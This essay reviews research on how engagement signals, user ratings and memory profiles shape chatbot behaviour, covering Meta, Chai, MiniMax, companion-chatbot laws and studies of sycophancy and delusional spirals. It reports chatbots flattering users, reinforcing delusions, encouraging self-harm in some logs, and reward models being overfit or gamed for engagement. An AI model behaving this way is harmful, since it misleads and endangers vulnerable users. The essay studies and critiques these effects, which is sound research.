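The last two columns of the table come from tests the team runs before release. The old and new versions respond to the same messages, and the reward model picks the better response each time. A win rate of 50% means the two versions win equally often. User traffic is conversations with the public, and internal traffic is conversations with staff and contractors.

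Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, 70.7%, but in the A/B test its breadth barely changed and its depth fell by 2.9%. Its win rate on internal traffic had suggested a problem. It was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model scored the old version higher more often. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the reward model had learned what annotators liked within a certain range of responses, and reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model outside that range, where high scores were no longer good evidence that people would like a response.

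Other figures from the team suggest how narrow the range was. A reward model trained on annotations up to 18 November 2024, a week before version 12 came out, agreed with annotators in 63% of comparisons from its newest batch of live chats. On the next batch, from late December, it agreed in 55%, so a few weeks of change in the conversations had removed most of its advantage over guessing.

Nie and colleagues responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65% and ideally be around 60%. A developer following this rule deliberately accepts a lower score than it could get, because the score is only an estimate of what the developer wants.

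The idea is sensible, but their figures don't support that particular number very well. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic and was one of the most successful releases. Version 14, built after the rule was in place, reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 14's win rate was 64.0% under a second kind of reward model, which compares two responses side by side, and Nie and colleagues mention a limit of 70% elsewhere. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, since no other version had a gap of more than 11 points. But with one failure in eight releases, almost any rule chosen afterwards will seem to fit.

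The team counted version 12 as a failure because people used it less. The ceiling protects Meta from models that score well but bore users, though it would not catch a model with a moderate score that keeps people chatting until three in the morning.

### How the characters' behaviour changed

The characters became more cheerful and less preachy. Another language model classified about 45% of responses as positive in tone in the first version and about 60% later. The share with a preachy tone fell from around 25% to under 18%. The share of responses that violated instructions from the characters' creators fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On user traffic, needless refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15.

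Most of the shift to a warmer tone came before the public launch, when the team relied mainly on annotators and internal testers, so public feedback doesn't explain most of it. The appendix gives positive tone only up to version 8, where it reached 63.0%, and preachy tone only for versions 3 to 6. The percentage changes that Nie and colleagues quote for all fifteen versions match these shorter periods exactly. Paid raters who look for engaging responses can apparently make a model more cheerful without feedback from millions of users.

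None of the published measures tests for sycophancy. The preachy score would fall if a character stopped moralising about a user's diet, which is an improvement, but also if it stopped objecting to a user's plan to quit their medication, which is dangerous. A test in which users say things that deserve disagreement would distinguish the two.

Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the annotation guidelines and the data. Their table of results shows no such rise. Emojis appear in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' responses, compared with 27.8% in version 1, and the table has no figures after version 12.

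A separate experiment shows that emojis can spread without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to imitation, because language models copy the style of the conversation so far, and the training conversations contained emojis from earlier versions. This small feedback loop runs through conversation records and requires no change in users' tastes. Their solution was to clean the records as well as the reward.

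### Meta's safeguards and the missing outcomes

Meta defends its process by citing several checks. Automatic classifiers examine characters when users create or edit them, and reject any that fail a safety rule. Unclear cases go to human reviewers. During a chat, the system blocks unsafe messages from the user or the character. Before release, a new model must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The team also tracks features such as length, formatting and emojis, so that training doesn't reward style over substance. Meta keeps user signals out of reinforcement learning, which is arguably another safeguard, given what happened with hearts and thumbs-up elsewhere.

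Nie and colleagues also argue that publishing their methods brings some scientific rigour to an industry that has disclosed very little. This is fair, because anyone can now see that Meta measured its characters' effect on use to a tenth of a percentage point.

But the safeguards apply to messages, characters and models, and none of them tracks individual users over time. Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, and they cite other people's research on chatbots and emotional health. They report no measure of loneliness, sleep, dependence, time with friends, or even satisfaction a month later. The only result that extends past the test week is the chart of cumulative engagement. Their work is therefore strong evidence that use can shape an assistant, but it provides none about the assistant's effects on its users.

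Meta had already assigned users at random to different versions, so it could have collected the missing data without a new kind of experiment. Keeping each group on its version for some weeks and then asking both groups a few questions would have shown whether the 19.4% gain in depth made users happier.

### Chai and MiniMax

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters, had published a simpler version of this approach three years earlier in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The chat model, GPT-J, wrote four possible responses each time, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method did not change the chat model's weights.

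The reward model learned without annotators, from signals in the conversations such as whether the user kept writing or pressed the button for a different response. With enough data, this made conversations up to 70% longer. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the company compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
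|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have stayed for a month, 13 would have stayed with the best version. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The paper reads like a draft, with a few numbers still marked "X", which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

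The table shows that rewarding continued conversation, a signal much like Meta's p(continue), lengthened chats the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding requests for a different response, which are closer to complaints, kept twice as many extra users while barely lengthening their conversations. So even a company that cares only about retention has a reason not to train for the longest possible chat.

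Explicit ratings were less useful for training. About 84% of the ratings on Chai's app gave the maximum of four stars, so they carried little information. A reward model trained to predict four-star responses had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained only to avoid one- and two-star responses lengthened conversations by about 10%. Like Meta, Chai reported nothing about its users except how much they used the product. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot, which left them nothing else to measure.

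MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, gives a more recent account. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* warns that models trained directly on likes, session length or number of turns tend to overfit to extreme, low-quality, clickbait-like content or become bland. The company instead has a large team of annotators use the live product as stand-ins for users. It filters their signals and discards any that favour a response below a minimum quality. It also stops training early, because in role-play its models begin to overfit by the second pass through the data.

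MiniMax and Meta's character team both found raw user signals too easy to game and turned to paid annotators. They said they switched because the signals made the product worse. This gives users some protection from crude tricks that are also bad for business, such as an endless "bye" or a clickbait plot twist, but not from effects that users like and that keep them coming back.

MiniMax also had trouble testing new models on loyal users. People who had talked to a character for months often rejected a new model, even one that MiniMax considered better, because the character no longer sounded right. Some complained on social media and others switched back to the old version, so MiniMax considered testing only with characters that users had never talked to. The earlier model had changed what users wanted, and those new preferences then affected which new models did well. MiniMax treated this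 as a measurement problem, but it is also one of the few published signs of the full feedback loop in a commercial product.

### Laws against designing for engagement

In January 2025, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would at first have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from, among other things, offering unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, and encouraging increased engagement. By July the duty had been narrowed to preventing "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it in the same way.

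Lawmakers then dropped the bill's ban on reward systems such as unlockable content and personalised reminders, The Decoder reported shortly before the bill passed. Other amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted video games and smart speakers. They also narrowed the requirement to remind users every three hours that the chatbot is artificial, so that it covered only users the operator knew were minors. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

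California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the law's main duties: telling users that they are talking to an AI, having protocols for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and protecting minors. Operators must send the state annual reports from July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue. These rules would not prevent a company from choosing its next model by how often people return. A follow-up bill that reached the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2026 proposed stronger protections for minors, including against sexual content.

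China has gone further with a regulation on AI companions. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned that a draft would place significant new burdens on companies. Five government agencies published the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, said the rules aim to curb emotional dependency.

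Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules that bar providers from designing services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Providers also may not cater excessively to users in ways that cause dependence or damage real relationships, which comes close to a legal ban on sycophancy. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that the content is AI-generated and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. A character may not keep talking to stop a user from leaving. Companies also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

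The rules cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so they exclude question-answering, work assistants and customer service. Latham & Watkins think the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) even when someone is physically harmed, but regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop offering the service.

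A Just Security commentary urges the United States to learn from China's approach and treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages, since US state laws concentrate on children and suicide. The Chinese rules do address the right problem more directly, but it is less clear that they would catch the way it is likely to arise. MiniMax writes that it aims to "continuously deepen emotional bonds", and a regulator could ask whether that amounts to designing for dependence. A company that merely releases whichever version people use most may end up with the same product without ever writing down such an aim. The two-hour notice has a similar gap, because someone who chats for twenty minutes, fifteen times a day, would never see it.

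The filing requirements may matter more. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service. Meta has published neither figure for its characters.

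## What conversation records show about ratings, length and harm

Meta measured how much longer people chatted with each new version of its characters, but it did not publish what the longer chats contained. Other researchers have studied the messages in large collections of conversations. If a certain kind of message is common in conversations that run long or get a thumbs-up, a system trained on length or ratings could learn to produce more of it.

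### Romance and long conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Participants came from a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and a few referrals by journalists. The team included only logs with signs of delusional thinking. About half of the 19 involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

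The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. The team defined 28 kinds of message, which it called codes, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted.

Gemini's labels are rough. They matched the majority of three human raters on 78% of a 560-item test set, and most of the errors were false alarms. Accuracy also varied by code. The raters confirmed the label on 11 of the 12 test messages that Gemini labelled as a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but on only 4 of the 13 it labelled as a chatbot telling the user that their ideas had grand significance.

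For each code, the team fitted a regression to predict how much of the conversation was still to come:

$$\log(\text{messages remaining}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times (\text{code present}) + \beta_2 \times (\text{fraction completed})$$

The value $e^{\beta_1}$ is the estimated ratio of a conversation's remaining length with the code to its remaining length without it. The ratio was more than 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 1.5 when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

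The regression can't show that a declaration of love doubles the length of a conversation, because it compares messages at the same relative position, and the number of messages remaining halfway through a conversation is half its total length. Suppose one conversation is a 20-message chat about tax and another is a 1,000-message romance. Halfway through, 10 messages remain in the first and 500 in the second. The regression would give romance a ratio of 50 even if romantic messages had no effect on whether people replied.

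The result therefore means that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, long conversations may give romance time to develop, or the same people may be inclined to both. About a fifth of all chatbot messages were romantic, but the average participant's share was only 9%, so the heaviest users received a large share of the romantic messages. Moore and colleagues allow for causation in either direction in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations. A stronger test would compare the same person's conversations at the same message count and check whether a romantic reply made another message more likely.

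Everyone in the sample reported harm, and there was no comparison group, so the logs can't show how often long romantic conversations end badly or how common they are among other users.

Even so, a correlation may be enough to skew a reward model. If a predictor such as Meta's p(continue) gave romantic responses higher scores because they tend to appear in long conversations, training on those scores would make the assistant more romantic. The developer would need an A/B test to find out whether people actually stayed longer.

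A system that counted messages would also fail to distinguish replies that discourage self-harm from replies that encourage it. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. The 10% figure may be too high, because the raters confirmed only 3 of 10 test messages that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm.

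### What users rate highly

Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?*, covers a much broader group of people, drawing on 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

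One of its examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It could also pressure them into putting economic growth above wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their view. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. They rated validating a questionable belief as moderate and confirming a delusion as severe.

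One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a severe case as moderate would still count as agreement.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's statement that the assistant's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

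The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to tell the assistant.

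In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had already been distorted. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to avoid harm that users had noticed by the time they gave a rating, but it might also learn to cause harm that they had not noticed.

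Part of that contrast follows from how the researchers identified each group. They recognised adopted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and distorted actions by remarks such as "it wasn't me". People who write the first kind of remark are more likely to give a thumbs-up. The result for potential harm is more informative because it doesn't depend on the user expressing gratitude or regret. It also held across subjects, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships can't fully explain it. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated an assistant that disagreed.

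The share of rated conversations with concerning features rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once, and the rise took several months. The rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't account for all of it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

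The people giving ratings may have changed too. Suppose that 1,000 ratings include 400 complaints about faulty code and 30 ratings of concerning conversations, or 3%. If better models eliminate 300 of the complaints, the same 30 make up 4.3% of the remaining 700 ratings. *Who's in Charge?* also raises the possibility of a feedback loop, in which each release changes who uses Claude, how they behave and who rates it.

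Reward models need not be based on raw ratings, so the researchers also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the best answer from increasingly large sets. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, their share among the selected answers would have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed. The reward model therefore neither favoured such answers, as users apparently did, nor steered selection away from them. The test is imprecise because the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

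### Beliefs that grow within a conversation

In most of the groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. Typically the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on top. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) had proposed an explanation for this pattern, called bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people sharing and reinforcing the same delusion.

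Their account starts from the sycophancy that training on ratings can produce. A user who suspects that co-workers are plotting gets a fluent, confident reply that takes the suspicion seriously, and becomes surer of it. The user's next message is more suspicious, and because the assistant bases its reply on the whole conversation, the reply becomes more suspicious too. This loop needs no retraining and can happen within an evening. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis, social anxiety or few human contacts to be at greater risk.

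The paper presented this as a hypothesis and described many aspects of it as speculative. Two of its authors had seen similar dynamics in patients at their clinics. The only experiment used 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in each side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. This shows how GPT-4o-mini responds to suspicious text, including text written by another copy of itself, but the experiment did not test how people's beliefs change.

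*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with *folie à deux* may be "more figurative than accurate", since the original idea requires one person to be genuinely psychotic, which a chatbot can't be. It also points out that nobody knows what diagnosis most people in the reported cases would receive.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the hypothesis on real conversations, using the logs of the same 19 people. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, which was true of 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots'. Their statistical model treats every such message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. After $k$ turns, the remaining push is

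$$\beta e^{-\lambda k}$$

where $\beta$ is its initial strength and $\lambda$ is how fast it fades. They estimated both numbers for four paths of influence.

| Path | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

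The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so an average of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message endorses a delusion. A user's delusional message had a large effect on the chatbot, but the effect was almost gone two turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed an idea, it tended to keep endorsing it. If this is right, teaching an assistant to flatter less would not fully solve the problem, because the assistant also needs to be able to retract earlier statements.

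When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse. This result is the best evidence so far for mutual reinforcement, but it shows only that chatbots' messages help to predict users' later ones. A change of subject could make both sides sound delusional without either influencing the other. The labelling may also have contributed to the result. The software read the three preceding messages before labelling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected the label on the user's next message. A half-life of less than three turns describes what happens within a conversation, so it doesn't indicate whether a belief lasts until the following week.

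### Do new versions narrow what people talk about?

Opinions could also spread more slowly through retraining, as each version of an assistant learns from people the previous one influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could eventually leave a population stuck with false beliefs. Their study is one of the few that try to observe the whole loop in real use.

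They begin with a mathematical model in which one assistant and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same quantity. Each user has some private evidence. The assistant gives each user's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the assistant's a weight of $\lambda_2$. The users don't realise that the assistant learned its view partly from them, so they treat their own opinion as independent confirmation when it comes back. The group settles on a false belief if

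$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which an opinion grows each time it passes from the assistant to the users and back. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in each direction give a factor of exactly 1. If both weights are 0.11, the opinion grows by 21% each time and eventually outweighs new evidence. If both are 0.09, it shrinks by 19% each time and the group finds the truth. The factor would not necessarily exceed 1 for a service with millions of users, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion when it comes from a larger crowd.

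The team also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the copies' opinions converged near one end of the range. The researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulations illustrate the theory more than they test it.

The real-world test used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic has noted that outside researchers must choose between AI companies' own analyses and public datasets like this, which lean towards casual use. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Diversity is high if two concepts chosen at random from users' messages are usually far apart on the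 tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

They looked for a change in the trend on the day the site switched to a new version of a model. In its simplest form, the method fits

$$D(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t - t_0)$$

where $D$ is diversity and $t_0$ is the date of the switch. The slope is $b$ before the switch and $b + c$ after it, so a negative $c$ means that the trend turned downward. It does not have to mean that diversity fell, because a rise that slows down also counts. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new users, should not change course on exactly that day.

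On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the team could test. Other measures of diversity largely supported this result for two of the switches but were mixed for the third, a GPT-3.5 update. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's, which the hypothesis did not predict. The team also followed the most active 1% of users individually, taking account of who they were and how they used the site. All six estimates pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

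The drops may have other explanations. The site's GPT-4 data has a four-month gap, and people may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways from its first day, so people may have found it better for some subjects and worse for others. The measure records which concepts people bring up rather than what they believe, so two users who argue opposite sides of a question could look very similar. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

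The step from users back to the model is the hardest part of the loop to establish. OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat's conversations, and the team assumes only that these resemble ChatGPT conversations in general. The graph could look the same if OpenAI had changed the model's style and that change, rather than training on user data, had narrowed people's interests. A developer could tell these explanations apart by training one version with recent user data and another without it, then giving each to a random group of users for several months.

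## Memory and user profiles: change without retraining

Unlike retraining, memory changes an assistant for one person and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Someone who has used ChatGPT for six months and someone who signed up this morning can ask the same model the same question and get different advice, because the model receives different text before it answers.

### From a conversation to a profile

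Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe how a typical memory system works:

1. The system reads past conversations and extracts short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian" or "prefers short answers".
2. It stores these statements in a memory bank.
3. When the user asks something new, it retrieves the memories that seem related.
4. It adds them to the text the model reads, and the model answers.

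*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many public assistants skip the third step and give the model the whole list at the start of each conversation.

A model with weights $\theta$ gives an answer $y$ to a question $q$ with probability $f_\theta(y \mid q)$. With stored memories $M$, the probability becomes $f_\theta(y \mid M, q)$. Months of use change $M$, but $\theta$ stays the same until the developer releases a new model.

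ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved notes. Since 10 April 2025 it has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. It does this through a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which goes through the chat history and selects what to keep. In a later version, users can read and correct a summary sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, as shown in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

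OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. However, Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a user request. About half contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) had a direct basis in what the user had said, but even an accurate profile can skew an answer.

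Suppose Ines, the nurse who wants to open a café, asks whether she should sign a five-year lease this week. The lease gives her no right to leave early. With memory switched off, the assistant advises her to wait. It explains that she would owe rent for five years even if the café closed after one, and suggests she ask for the right to leave after two years.

With memory on, the model first reads in Ines's profile that she has wanted a café for years, likes encouragement, and finds her sister's caution draining. It congratulates her on getting this far, says that the perfect moment never comes, and mentions the missing exit clause only as something she could raise with the landlord. Nothing in the profile is relevant to whether the lease is good. If it had recorded that her savings would cover four months' rent, memory could have made the warning stronger.

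OpenAI's published measures of progress might not distinguish these two uses of memory. According to company figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, "preference adherence" rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. An assistant that encouraged Ines because she likes encouragement could score well on such a measure.

### Two weeks of real conversations

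OpenAI said that stored details sometimes make sycophancy worse, but gave no figures. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the researchers' chatbot, which ran GPT 4.1 Mini, for the text questions they would normally ask an assistant. On average, each student asked 90 questions spread over about ten different days, all in one continuous conversation of about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

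Jain and colleagues studied two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects a user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, such as explaining tax policy in conservative terms to a conservative.

To measure the first kind, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. Each adapted post ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and a response counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. GPT-4o graded the responses, and its grades matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

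Five models answered each question with no history, with a student's conversation, and with a memory profile that software had distilled from that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with the conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
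| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are regression coefficients, so they are in percentage points. Gemini's rate would rise from 30% to about 75%, so it would find no fault with about three in four people whom the forum had blamed.

In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the conversation did not. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user, but their design can't separate the two effects. The distinction matters to developers because rewording an instruction is much easier than redesigning a memory system.

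Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user. When the team filled the history with unrelated artificial conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini, that is as large as the effect of the student's own conversation. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the team had to leave out.

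For perspective sycophancy, the students themselves rated how closely explanations of ten US political topics matched their views. Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini wrote the explanations with and without the student's conversation history. On average, the history made no significant difference. But explanations did match more closely when the model had correctly worked out a student's politics from the conversation, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale compared with students whose politics it couldn't guess.

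### Warranted and inappropriate agreement

Every person in the Reddit dilemmas was in the wrong by the forum's standards, so any response that found no fault could count as a failure. In ordinary use people are often right, and a good assistant agrees with them when they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Meta, is built around this distinction. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant endorses what users say about the world, their wishes or themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or maintain its position.

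Their grader, a language model, first labels the user's claim, for instance as valid, invalid, contested, or based on religion or values. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Explicitly validating an accurate claim is fine, but strongly challenging one is the opposite error to inappropriate agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 responses. In all 24 mismatches, it found inappropriate agreement where most of the raters saw none, so its rates of inappropriate agreement are probably somewhat too high.

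Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this method to look for pressure to agree in the preferences people express, the written criteria that AI judges follow, and user profiles.

### Do ratings teach flattery?

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer to be told they are right, and that training on their preferences teaches models to tell them so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether people have this preference, using three public datasets of choices between responses. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by paid crowdworkers who imagined they had asked the question themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

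For each comparison, the grader scored how agreeable the preferred response was and how agreeable the rejected one was.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In all three datasets, the responses were most often equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference is real but weak, and part of it was for justified agreement. When users made accurate factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

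The datasets differed most on claims that needed correction. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether people reward misplaced validation seems to depend on who they are and what the researchers ask them to judge.

These results weaken the claim that people simply like flattery, and suggest that developers could reduce the problem by changing how they collect and balance preference data. They are less reassuring about feedback from users. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to a thumbs-up button, because it is the only one in which people judged answers to their own questions, and its gap of +23.4 is the largest for any dataset in the team's published breakdown. Someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend may be more pleased by a yes than a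 paid annotator rating the same answer.

A weak preference can also have a large effect after training, because reinforcement learning applies it to every response. A reward model trained on many examples of agreement with accurate users, and few of inaccurate users being corrected, may learn to favour agreement in general, even if the agreement in those examples was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because they trained no model on the three datasets.

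Their second experiment shows that training can increase flattery without human ratings. Developers sometimes have a language model judge responses against a rubric, a set of written criteria. The team searched for desirable-sounding values that were likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

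The team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, twice for each value, once with a rubric that favoured the value and once with one that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, and those trained to favour the opposites in 36.9%. The difference of 2.95 points grew steadily from 0.34 at step 10. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore can't show how often developers make this mistake, but it gives them another possible cause of inappropriate agreement to check before blaming their users.

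### What a profile adds

The third experiment tested memory directly. The team wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people and gave them to 14 models. Each message contained a claim that a good assistant should not simply accept. In some conditions, the model first read a paragraph about the person, a long conversation, or both. The long conversations had about 32,000 tokens, close to what Jain's students produced in two weeks.

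| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation by the same person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long series of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The maths, science and coding questions alone | −1.45 |

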